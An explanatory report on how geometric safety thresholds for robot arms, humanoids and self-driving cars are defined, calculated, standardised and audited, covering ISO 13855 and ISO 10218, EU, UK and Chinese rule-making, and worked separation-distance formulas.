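# Who sets the geometric safety rules for robots and self-driving vehicles, and how the numbers are chosen and audited

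## What a geometric safety rule is and where its numbers come in

A geometric safety rule is a condition on positions, distances, speeds or zones that a machine must meet to avoid injuring people. Engineers write these rules for factory robot arms, humanoids, drones and self-driving cars. Some of these machines repeat a fixed program, while others run embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts on the physical world through a machine, without each movement being programmed in advance. The rules take the same form for both, and each rule contains at least one number that somebody chose.

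When a person walks towards a small robot arm on a workbench with no fence around it, the arm must come to rest before the person reaches it. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) works through this case for the UR3, a light arm. With the arm moving at 0.5 m/s and the person assumed to walk at 1.6 m/s, the minimum distance is about 0.8 m, which the person would cover in half a second. The arm must stop if the person is that close to its base or closer.

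This rule has four parts:

- a measured quantity: the distance from the base of the arm to the person;
- a threshold, which is the number at which behaviour changes from allowed to forbidden: 0.8 m;
- an assumption about how people behave: the person comes straight at the arm, at a walk;
- a prescribed response: the arm stops.

Changing any of the four changes the protection, even when the threshold stays the same. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, uses the distance from the person to the robot's surface rather than to its base. If the arm is reaching half a metre towards the person, someone 0.8 m from the base is only 0.3 m from the gripper. The assumption about walking speed matters just as much. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) notes that systems typically use a fixed figure instead of monitoring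 the human's speed. Someone running at 3 m/s would cover the 0.8 m in about a quarter of a second.

The response can be to slow down rather than stop. The same paper describes a common layout with a green area where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow one where it slows and a red one where it stops. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the robot's speed falls linearly between an outer warning field and an inner protective field. The wrong response can also cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was.

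The 0.8 m is calculated from numbers that come from different sources. The walking speed comes from a standard, ISO 13855. A standard is a technical document that a committee of experts agrees on and a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes. The arm's speed is half the nominal speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The allowances for measurement error depend on the sensor. The integrator, the firm that builds a robot into a particular workplace and assesses the risks there, usually puts these numbers together for a given room. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, says in its *Technical Manual* that some manufacturers and employers act as their own integrators.

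Joe Falco, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), told a reader of Tech Briefs that how a robot detects a person is "an implementation detail" that the safety standards leave mainly to the integrator. In one of his set-ups, laser scanners scanned across the floor at ankle height. Scanners at that height detect a person's feet, but a hand may be well ahead of them, so the safety distance needs an extra allowance for reach, which engineers call the intrusion distance.

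### The safety layer

A robot's software runs in a loop. Sensors measure where things are, a planner or a learned policy works out the next movement, and a controller sends it to the motors as a command. A learned policy is a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements, and its behaviour comes more from training than from written instructions. A separate component usually applies the safety rule after the planner or policy has chosen a movement, and it can override the command before the motors carry it out.

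*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an early example built by NIST, in which laser scanners measure the position and velocity of people and other moving objects in the robot's workspace. The safety system combines those readings with the robot's reported position and velocity, computes a safe distance, and sends the robot controller a command to stop or restart. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) also assigns the monitoring to external observer systems added to the cell.

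The same arrangement now applies to learned policies. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, divides a safety filter into a monitor, which evaluates each proposed command, and an intervention mechanism, which replaces the unsafe ones. The monitor's alarm protects people only if some component has the authority to act on it.

The monitor also has to look ahead because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains, an action that breaks no rule now can still bring the machine to a point from which it cannot avoid breaking one. For example, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 56 m to stop when braking hard at 8 m/s², so it cannot stop in time if a stationary obstacle is 40 m ahead. One common tool for this is the control barrier function, a formula that scores how far a machine is from breaking a rule and limits its commands so that the score never drops below zero. The machine may approach the boundary,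 but only more and more slowly.

Engineers keep these rules outside the learned policy mainly because nobody can read a threshold off the weights of a neural network. Training can make a policy tend to keep away from people, but an inspector who wants to know whether it stops at 0.8 m or 0.6 m has to run it many times, and even then will not have covered every situation. A separate layer holds the number in one place, where an inspector can look it up and an integrator can change it. It also reduces what engineers have to prove. *Physical AI* points out that a separate mechanism can hold a general-purpose policy within a narrower scope that engineers have validated.

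The separation also leaves developers free to train the policy however they like, as *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) notes of runtime filters generally. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), the policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. The experimenters kept the model's weights fixed and added a filter that intervened based only on the geometry of the work cell.

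Safety training on language does not replace a geometric rule. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, points out that guardrails on text do not verify whether a movement respects physical limits. The sentence "Put the box on the shelf" is harmless, but a robot that carries it out could hit someone whose head is in the way.

If developers train a policy without the filter, the machine can jerk back and forth at the boundary, because the policy may keep proposing a forbidden movement and the filter may keep blocking it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proposes training the policy with the filter already in place and deploying the two together. The sensors are another weakness. Feng and colleagues mention attacks that feed false signals to a lidar, the laser sensor many vehicles use to detect obstacles.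 A safety layer that relies on such a lidar will apply its threshold to an incorrect distance, even if the threshold itself is correct.

### Kinds of rule

The simplest rule is a keep-out zone, which can restrict either the robot or people. Mechanical stops on an arm's joints keep the arm out of part of the space it could otherwise reach, and *Vision and RTLS Safety Implementation in an Experimental Human—Robot Collaboration Scenario* lists them as a first way to restrict a robot. A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when someone crosses it, protects people who enter the robot's space. OSHA's manual distinguishes the maximum space, which is everything the machine could reach, from the restricted space, which is what remains after limits such as joint stops, and the operating space, which the machine uses for its task.

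The UR3 rule is an example of a separation distance. The general method is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops so that it halts before a person can reach it. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* defines the protective separation distance as the smallest distance at which the robot can still brake to a stop before a collision. Because this distance depends on the speed and direction of both the robot and the person, it can change from moment to moment. Integrators who want a simpler rule fix it at a worst-case value.

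A speed cap can be enforced without knowing where the person is. When a programmer stands beside an industrial robot and teaches it a movement with a hand-held control, the usual limit is 250 mm/s. OSHA (1987) quoted this limit from the 1986 American standard as 10 inches per second. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure as the ceiling for reduced speed in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots. The reasoning is presumably that a trained person can get clear of an arm moving that slowly. The figure is round in both units, which suggests that a committee chose it rather than deriving it from an experiment.

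Contact-force caps allow the robot to touch people but limit the force and pressure of the contact, a method called power and force limiting. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition gives limits for 29 regions of the body. These limits are based on measurements of the pain threshold, the force or pressure at which a test subject first reports slight pain. The machine complies with a force cap in much the same way as with the other rules. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) shows how to use the robot's mass and shape to convert the permitted force into a maximum speed towards the person.

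The corresponding rule on the road is a following gap, the distance or time a vehicle keeps behind the one in front. A gap of two seconds at 25 m/s is 50 m. The measured quantity is the distance to the car ahead, the assumption is about how hard that car's driver might brake, and the response is to ease off or brake. Control engineers have treated this as a barrier problem since at least 2014, when a paper cited in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) applied control barrier functions to adaptive cruise control.

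Most machines are subject to several rules at once, and the rules can conflict. For example, a car may have to cross a lane marking to keep its distance from a cyclist. A machine's rulebook is its full set of rules and their order of priority.

### Measured well, required rightly, kept in fact

Disputes about a safety number often mix three questions: whether the number is well measured, whether it is the right number to require, and whether the machine complies with it. Each question needs different evidence and often different people to answer it.

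A separation distance can be calculated correctly from poorly measured inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives an example for a larger arm, the UR10e, using a speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. The resulting separation distance is 0.236 m, before any allowance for human reach or for error in locating the person. But the inputs are inconsistent. An arm that brakes steadily from 5 m/s to rest in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which raises the separation distance to about 0.44 m. To stop steadily in 100 ms and 50 mm, the arm would have to start at only about 1 m/s. Anyone checking the rule would have to time the machine itself.

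Even if every input is sound, measurement alone cannot fix the threshold. Suppose a laboratory times a thousand factory workers as they walk and finds that 50% walk slower than 1.3 m/s (the 50th percentile) and 99% walk slower than 2.0 m/s (the 99th percentile). If the arm needs half a second to stop, using the 50th percentile allows 0.65 m for the person's approach, and using the 99th allows 1 m. Timing another ten thousand workers would estimate both percentiles more precisely, but someone would still have to choose which to use and decide whether the group should have included visitors or people who run.

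A longer safety distance covers more people but stops the robot more often, so somebody has to decide how many people the rule may leave uncovered and how much lost work to accept in return for protection. Somebody also has to choose the safety margin, which is the distance, time or force kept in reserve beyond what the expected case needs. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* shows how easily such a choice can be mistaken for the result of a measurement. Its method tracks where people stand in a cell, derives a new speed and safety distance, and compares the new configuration with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. The record of where people have stood is useful evidence, but the designers decided what to compare.

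In the EU, a harmonised standard is a European standard cited in the Official Journal. A manufacturer who follows one gets a legal presumption that the machine meets the law's requirements. This presumption affects how a court treats the manufacturer, but it doesn't show that the committee picked a good number.

Tests check whether a machine meets its numerical limit. An arm's stopping distance varies with its speed, load and extension, so a single trial is weak evidence. Hartmann and colleagues report that, for robots without built-in limits on stopping, the 2025 standard calls for manufacturers to provide stopping data at 33, 66 and 100 per cent of maximum speed, load and extension. For applications that permit contact, the standard requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures. For some products, a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products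 before sale, also reviews the evidence.

Engineers may gather such evidence into a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case for the UR3 would include the stopping records, the sensor tests and a reason for assuming that people in that room approach the arm at 1.6 m/s. In a workshop with trained staff, that reason might be short. If the owner moved the arm to a school, the stopping records would still be valid, but someone would have to justify again the assumption that people walk towards the arm rather than run.

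## Finding out who sets each number today

The UR3's 0.8 m depends on a legislature and an employer as well as the standards committee, the manufacturer and the integrator. The legislature imposed the general duty to prevent dangerous contact, and the employer who runs the arm can invalidate the calculation by fitting a longer gripper. Each of the five answers to different people, so someone who objects to the number has to find out who settled the disputed part.

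In an EU workplace the work is divided roughly like this:

| Who | What they settle | What they can change | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | The duty to prevent dangerous contact | The duty, and which machines need outside assessment | Governments and members of parliament, and those who lobby them |
| Standards committee | The formula and the 1.6 m/s walking speed | Any figure, when it revises the standard | National standards bodies, and the public through them |
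| Manufacturer | Stopping data, safety functions, factory settings | The design and the range of settings on offer | Customers and market surveillance authorities |
| Integrator | The 0.8 m for this room | Distance, speed, sensors and fences | The employer buying the system, and the authorities |
| Employer operating the arm | Tasks, tools and layout | All three, with a new risk assessment if the hazards change | Workers, their representatives and labour inspectors |

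The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027, contains no distances. It requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts by design or, where risks remain, to fit guards or protective devices. It also mentions the psychological stress of working beside a machine but gives no figure for it.

ISO/TC 199, ISO's committee on the safety of machinery, is responsible for ISO 13855, the source of the 1.6 m/s walking speed. A separate committee, ISO/TC 299, writes the robot standards, including ISO 10218. A school that thinks 1.6 m/s is too slow for running children would therefore need to raise this with ISO/TC 199 rather than the robotics committee.

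The maker of the arm cannot set the distance because it doesn't know the room where the arm will be used. Part 1 of ISO 10218 is for manufacturers and, as Hartmann and colleagues explain, treats a robot as "partly completed machinery", which becomes a working system only when somebody integrates it. Universal Robots, which makes the UR3, protects the adjustable safety limits on its arms with a password. The control screen shows a checksum, a short code that changes whenever someone alters the safety settings. An inspector who wrote down the code at approval can check later whether the settings have changed.

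The integrator works from Part 2 of ISO 10218 and records the site values in a risk assessment. This lists the hazards, the estimated likelihood and severity of each injury, and the measures chosen against it. The integrator can slow the arm, increase the distance or put up a fence. Under EU law, whoever completes the machine counts as its manufacturer and signs the declaration that it complies. The risk assessment is usually the document to ask for in a dispute over the 0.8 m, because it should give the reason for every input.

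An employer may not need anyone's permission to move a bench or give the arm a new task, yet either change can invalidate the assessment. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 newly covers misuse that an integrator could reasonably foresee, so an integrator should expect some of these changes. Under the Machinery Regulation, an employer who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. EU employers must also consult workers or their representatives on safety, but workers have no veto.

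### How an ISO committee agrees on a number

ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, DIN for Germany and ANSI for the United States. A national body can join a technical committee as a participating member, which lets it vote and nominate experts. The experts write the text in working groups. Under ISO's rules, they act in a personal capacity and do not represent their country. ISO does not pay their wages or travel, so their employers usually do.

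A standard starts as a proposal. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must support it, and in a large committee at least five must promise to send experts. The working group then prepares a committee draft. According to ISO's monthly bulletin (2026), the text becomes a draft international standard once the committee reaches consensus, and it then needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the member bodies that vote. A final draft then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold.

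ISO defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests". It doesn't require unanimity, so a single expert who dislikes a number can't block it. Whether there is consensus depends heavily on which interests count as important and whether anyone is there to voice them.

People outside the committee can comment through their national body. The MTA (2025), a British trade association for manufacturing technology, told its members that they could comment on a proposed standard for industrial mobile robots, ISO 26058-1, through BSI's website by 2 September 2025. The national committee on robotics, AMT/10, would consider the comments when deciding the UK's response. An objector in Britain therefore has to persuade AMT/10, which then has to persuade other countries.

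The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 went through this system. ISO/TC 299 prepared it with CEN/TC 310, its European counterpart, under an agreement that lets the international and European bodies share drafting work. Hartmann and colleagues count 81 defined terms in Part 1, up from 38 in the 2011 edition, among them "separation distance" and "protected space". The revision also moved most of ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification with the limits for contact between robots and people, into Part 2. ISO publishes technical specifications when a subject isn't yet ready for a full standard, so the move gave the contact limits a higher status.

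ISO reviews each standard at least every five years, but the committee can decide to leave the text unchanged. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 lasted fourteen years. Someone who misses the comment period on a draft may wait a long time for the next one.

### The standard for humanoids

ISO/TC 299 is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must keep balancing to stay upright. A robot arm bolted to a bench is safest when its motors stop, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on somebody. ZDNet Korea (2026) reported a talk on this problem by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at A3, the US trade association for automation. Franklin said the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is, since designs differ in their number of arms and legs and some have wheels. The committee therefore defined the category by the hazard of falling, grouping two-legged, four-legged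 and self-balancing wheeled machines.

If a robot 1.7 m tall topples like a plank, it can hit a person standing 1.7 m away, even if its feet never move. A separation threshold based only on the robot's braking distance would leave out this reach.

The MTA circulated the reasons given for the project. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that actively balance. ISO 10218 does not cover the risks that come with mobility, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites. According to the proposal, robots that actively balance were already at work.

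ISO approved the project in May 2025. By February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea, more than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part, and the working group had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. Franklin gave May 2028 as the publication target and called the 36-month schedule fast for a standard. By June 2026 ISO listed the text as a committee draft under review, so the two wider votes were still to come. In January 2026 the German body DIN opened a matching project for a European version, prEN ISO 25785-1.

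Until ISO 25785-1 is published, a firm putting a humanoid into a factory has to work from general machinery standards and its own risk assessment. The standard will cover only industrial environments, so it won't apply to a humanoid in someone's kitchen. According to DIN's summary, it also excludes several kinds of industrial site and task, including freezers, underground work, explosive atmospheres and the handling of molten metal. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 also has exclusions, which according to Hartmann and colleagues include service robots meant for the public and consumer products for the home. An owner who moves the UR3 from a workshop to a school first needs to check whether the standard behind the number still applies.

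### Who attends, and who does not

*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* describes the ISO 25785-1 working group from the perspective of one participant, the robot component supplier Novanta. Meetings last several days and bring together "manufacturers, safety engineers, and technical experts", who debate the draft language in detail. Smaller groups meet in between to settle open questions. The account doesn't mention trade unions, consumer groups or insurers, but it is short and comes from a single vendor, so some of them may still attend.

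Better evidence is hard to get. The figure of 120 experts from 17 countries isn't broken down by employer, and ISO doesn't publish the membership of its working groups in a form that would let an outsider do this. ISO also has no quota for different interests in a working group. In the US, ANSI normally limits each interest category to a third of the seats on the body that votes on a safety standard. The EU helps to fund organisations that represent consumers, workers and small firms in standardisation, though they generally take part without a vote.

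The cost of attending meetings probably affects who takes part more than any formal rule does. The first three meetings on ISO 25785-1 took place on three continents within about eight months. A robot maker can treat the flights as a business expense, but a union with one safety officer has to take that officer away from all other work.

Franklin defends the system as transparent, open and consensus-based, and argues that a shared standard saves firms from redesigning a product for each country. Another argument for it is that the people who know how fast a robot arm can stop are mostly the people who build them. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025), a study of policy in the US, the EU and the UK, recommends promoting industry-led standards because they can offer clarity while legislation and international agreements catch up.

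The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli took a more critical view in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They argued that international standard-setting looks technical but produces winners and losers, and that those with early information and effective representation tend to win. Franklin's own advice to companies is consistent with this, since she described taking part in international standards as a strategy for market access. That gives a manufacturer a good reason to send an engineer to Seoul, but it doesn't give a warehouse worker a reason to go. The argument about expertise is strong for stopping times and formulas but weaker for choices such as which percentile of walkers to protect, where an engineer has no special authority.

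### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

ISO standards are voluntary when published, but in the EU they can gain legal force through a further process. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that supports a particular law. They adopt one, often a version of an ISO text, and the Commission assesses it and cites it in the Official Journal. A manufacturer that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply only after this citation, and only for the requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer may choose another method but then has to show from scratch that it meets the law, so most prefer the standard. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a standard falls short, it can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

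An integrator should therefore check which edition the Official Journal lists. A newer edition, even a better one, gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it there. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had an annex linking its clauses to EU law, but Hartmann and colleagues write that the 2025 edition works as an international document without that link. Under the Machinery Regulation, the Commission can also write its own common specifications where suitable harmonised standards are missing, in which case the Commission would set the number instead of the committee.

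Robots that use AI may come under a second EU law, the AI Act. Perlo and colleagues complain that its overlap with the machinery rules "creates confusing and tangled requirements". An amending law, the AI omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. So for robot makers, the Machinery Regulation applies first, including its requirement that a third party assess certain machines whose safety functions rely on machine learning.

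In the United States, OSHA has no regulation specific to robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on guarding machines, and on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. An inspector can use a consensus standard as evidence that the industry recognises a hazard and knows a workable remedy. ANSI/A3 R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, can serve as such evidence even though OSHA has never adopted it as law. Employers can contest a citation before an independent review commission, and workers can ask OSHA for an inspection.

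Customers can also push companies to follow standards. Standards aren't law, Franklin said, but a company has little choice but to comply once a customer or a regulator asks for certification. A small workshop buying one robot arm has much less leverage than a car maker buying five hundred.

### Paying to read the rules

ISO and its national members sell their standards to fund their work. To check the 0.8 m properly, a worker might need ISO 13855, both parts of ISO 10218 and the standard on risk assessment. The integrator will have bought these, but the worker usually hasn't, and a right to object to a number is less useful to someone who can't read how it was chosen.

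The EU's highest court dealt with part of this problem in March 2024. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and Right to Know, an Irish group, had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright, and a lower court agreed. The Court of Justice overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. Since people must be able to find out what the law requires of them, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

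The ruling is narrow. It concerned requests for documents held by the Commission, and the court did not strike down the copyright in standards or order ISO to publish its catalogue. The court's reasoning applies only to standards that have legal effects in the EU, so it doesn't cover a robot standard that the Commission has never cited, even if every integrator in Europe uses it. In 2023, an American appeals court similarly held that Public.Resource.Org could post standards that governments had written into law. That decision doesn't cover R15.06, because OSHA uses it only as evidence.

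### China: from recommended to mandatory standards

In China, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) organises the drafting of standards and can make them compulsory. It set up a standards committee for humanoid robots and embodied AI in December 2025. At its first annual meeting, on 28 February 2026, the committee published a plan for standards across the whole field, described in Huanqiu's *我国首个国家级人形机器人与具身智能标准体系发布* (2026). The plan has six parts: common foundations, computing and "brain-like" intelligence, limbs and components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It sorts standards into groups and contains few thresholds of its own. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users had worked on it.

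According to 陈 (2026), in *加速技术迭代,筑牢安全底线,中国首个“人形机器人标准体系”出炉*, this committee's vice-chairs include Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, and Peng Zhihui, a co-founder of AgiBot. Both companies are leading makers of humanoids. The founding plan, MIIT's *工业和信息化部人形机器人标准化技术委员会筹建方案*, provides for members from companies, research institutes and universities, and for a chair and vice-chairs who are officials, heads of institutes or eminent academics. It mentions no seats for workers or consumers. Under the plan, the Chinese Institute of Electronics hosts the secretariat and guarantees its funding.

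Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the ministry published a draft guideline calling for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with public comments open until 23 September. That autumn China's market regulator approved six national standards for humanoids, including one on how they perceive their surroundings. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists Daimon, a tactile-sensing company, among the drafters. The perception standard has the prefix GB/T, which means it is recommended, while mandatory national standards are marked GB alone.

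The mandatory standards are at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoids. Anyone who disagreed could fill in a form and email it to the ministry's science and technology department between 3 and 9 December. Seven days is very short, though the notice concerned only whether to start the nine projects. Chinese rules provide for a consultation of at least 60 days once a mandatory standard has been drafted.

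The ethics standard in the package has attracted the most attention. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists its proposed requirements. A humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot, limit "excessive" emotional companionship and have a single control that switches off its emotional mode. It would also need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. This last rule depends on the user's consent, which force measurements cannot establish, while the contact limits in ISO 10218 cap force and pressure whether or not the person wants to be touched.

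Distances, speeds and forces are more likely to appear in the standard on mechanical safety, one of the other eight. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that drafting the ethics standard should take 18 months and that UBTech, Unitree and AgiBot are taking part alongside public bodies and universities. If work begins soon after the notice, it would finish in mid-2028, about when ISO hopes to publish ISO 25785-1. A company selling in both markets could then have to follow the Chinese standards by law and the ISO standard because its customers expect it to. Many of the same manufacturers would have helped write both.

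### The United Kingdom: a driver as the benchmark

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety benchmark for self-driving vehicles but leaves the numbers to others. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for a level of safety equal to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. Ministers must consult bodies representing the industry, road users and road safety before putting the statement before Parliament. The members of an ISO working group have no statutory duty to consult anyone.

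The phrase is close to one that British courts already use. A person commits the offence of dangerous driving if they drive far below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The benchmark is therefore stricter than how the average motorist drives, since the average motorist sometimes texts or drives tired.

The Act's careful-driver benchmark still has to be turned into a number before a car can use it. The Highway Code advises drivers to leave at least two seconds to the vehicle in front on faster roads in good conditions, and at least double that in the wet. A developer could adopt those gaps, or argue that a car with quicker reactions is just as safe at 1.5 seconds. The Act doesn't specify which is right. The developer proposes the behaviour and the government decides whether to authorise the vehicle, so they settle many of the thresholds in discussions the public may never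 see. But the benchmark is easy to understand, and anyone can argue about whether a careful driver would have left more room.

### Who decides inside the firm

Where no specific standard exists, the number may depend on an argument between colleagues. A lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that builds humanoid robots, concerns such an argument. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California in November 2025, alleging that the company fired him for raising safety concerns.

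CNBC reported the main allegations that month. Gruendel says he warned senior managers that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also says the company gutted a safety plan after he had presented it to prospective investors and they had invested. Figure denied the claims. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Neither side's account is a court finding.

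The dispute is still useful to someone judging a threshold because it concerns who had the final say. By Gruendel's account, he could write a safety plan, but the executives above him could cut it. If so, the limits on the robot held only as long as those executives supported him. A buyer can ask any robot maker who can change a safety limit, whether that person is also responsible for the delivery date, and whether the firm records when managers overrule a safety engineer. California law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, but it doesn't give a safety engineer the power to stop a product from shipping.

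## Setting a separation distance

Engineers calculate a robot's separation distance by adding up how far the person and the robot can each travel before the robot stops, plus allowances for what the sensors may miss. They can measure most of the inputs on the robot itself, but they have to assume how fast a person will approach. Developers of self-driving cars use a similar calculation for the gap to the car in front, and it also depends on assumptions about how other people will behave.

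### The formula for robots

If the robot brakes steadily, the required distance is:

S = H × (R + V/A) + V × R + V²/(2A) + C + Z

- S is the required distance between the person and the nearest hazardous moving part.
- H is the speed at which the person approaches.
- R is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes too close until the brakes begin to act.
- V is the robot's speed towards the person.
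- A is the robot's deceleration, so V/A is the time it takes to brake.
- C is the intrusion distance, the allowance for reach past the sensor.
- Z is the possible error in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

The person may keep walking while the robot reacts and brakes, so H multiplies both the reaction time and the braking time. The robot continues at full speed during its reaction time and then needs a further V²/(2A) to stop.

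In an example from Yang and colleagues, the person walks at 1.6 m/s. The robot moves at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.2 s and brakes at 2.0 m/s², so braking takes half a second.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.5) | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel while it reacts | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.0) | 0.25 m |
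| Intrusion and position uncertainty | assumed | 0.33 m |
| Required distance | | 1.90 m |

The person's movement accounts for nearly 60 per cent of the total. If the person walks at 0.8 m/s and nothing else changes, the required distance falls to 1.34 m. It rises to 2.18 m at 2.0 m/s and to 2.88 m for someone running at 3 m/s. Each extra 0.1 m/s adds 7 cm because the person keeps moving during the 0.7 s this robot takes to stop.

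Slowing the robot also shortens the distance the person covers before the robot stops, because it stops sooner from a lower speed. At 0.5 m/s, the required separation for the same robot falls from 1.90 m to 1.21 m. More than half of that reduction comes from the person having less time to approach.

The inputs change as the machine ages. Yang and colleagues recalculate their example for a robot with weaker brakes (1.2 m/s² instead of 2.0), a reaction time 60 ms longer and 10 cm more sensing uncertainty. The required distance rises from 1.90 m to 2.86 m, and the brakes account for 0.70 m of the increase. A person standing 2.0 m away would be 0.86 m too close but would still pass a check against the original distance. An integrator who calculates the distance only once, at commissioning, therefore needs either to include a margin for wear or to set a date for measuring again.

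The intrusion distance depends heavily on the sensor. For a light curtain, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects 30 mm objects needs an extra 128 mm. A laser scanner near the floor, which detects only feet, needs far more. The 2010 edition of ISO 13855 sets this allowance at 1,200 mm minus 0.4 times the height of the scanning plane, with a minimum of 850 mm. For a scanner 300 mm above the floor, that is 1.08 m. Using this instead of the 0.33 m in the example raises the required distance to 2.65 m before any allowance for position error, a larger change than the one from walking speed to reaching speed.

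Simplifying the formula can also introduce errors. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes an arm with a reaction time of 0.1 s and a stopping time of 0.43 s, which gives 0.85 m for the person's travel. For the robot's travel, the paper uses half the arm's top speed to account for braking. This is correct for steady braking, but the arm is still moving at full speed during the reaction time. Using the half-speed figure there too would make the distance too short, by 5 cm at 1 m/s.

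Engineers can use the formula to calculate a distance from a speed or a speed from a distance. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* uses the robot's speed to calculate the radius of the field that a laser scanner must watch. Other systems measure the distance continuously and calculate the highest speed the robot may use. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this second use and applies it to a UR10e arm. With the paper's values (a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s², a 0.25 m allowance and a person walking at 1.6 m/s), the arm may move at about 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and 0.56 m/s at 1 m, and it must be at rest at 0.49 m.

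### Where the walking speed comes from

ISO 13855 assumes an approach speed of 1.6 m/s for a walking body and 2.0 m/s for a hand or arm. For a finely spaced light curtain, the 2010 edition starts with the higher speed because a reaching hand may arrive first, but it permits the lower speed if the calculated distance exceeds half a metre. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 adopted 1.6 m/s as its default. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* notes that this default applies only when the person's actual speed is not monitored. NIST helped prepare the specification's section on speed and separation monitoring.

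Both speeds are older than collaborative robots. The European standard EN 999 used them in 1998, and ISO adopted that text as the first edition of ISO 13855. That edition (ISO, 2002) had an informative annex, which set no requirements, on walking speeds and stride lengths. In the 2024 edition, ISO describes the approach speeds as "time tested and proven in practical experience", but cites no study, age group or percentile. Practical experience is evidence for the speeds if factories have applied them for decades without many people reaching a machine before it stopped. But that experience comes from fenced presses and light curtains in workplaces with trained adults, so it provides little evidence about a robot in a corridor full of visitors.

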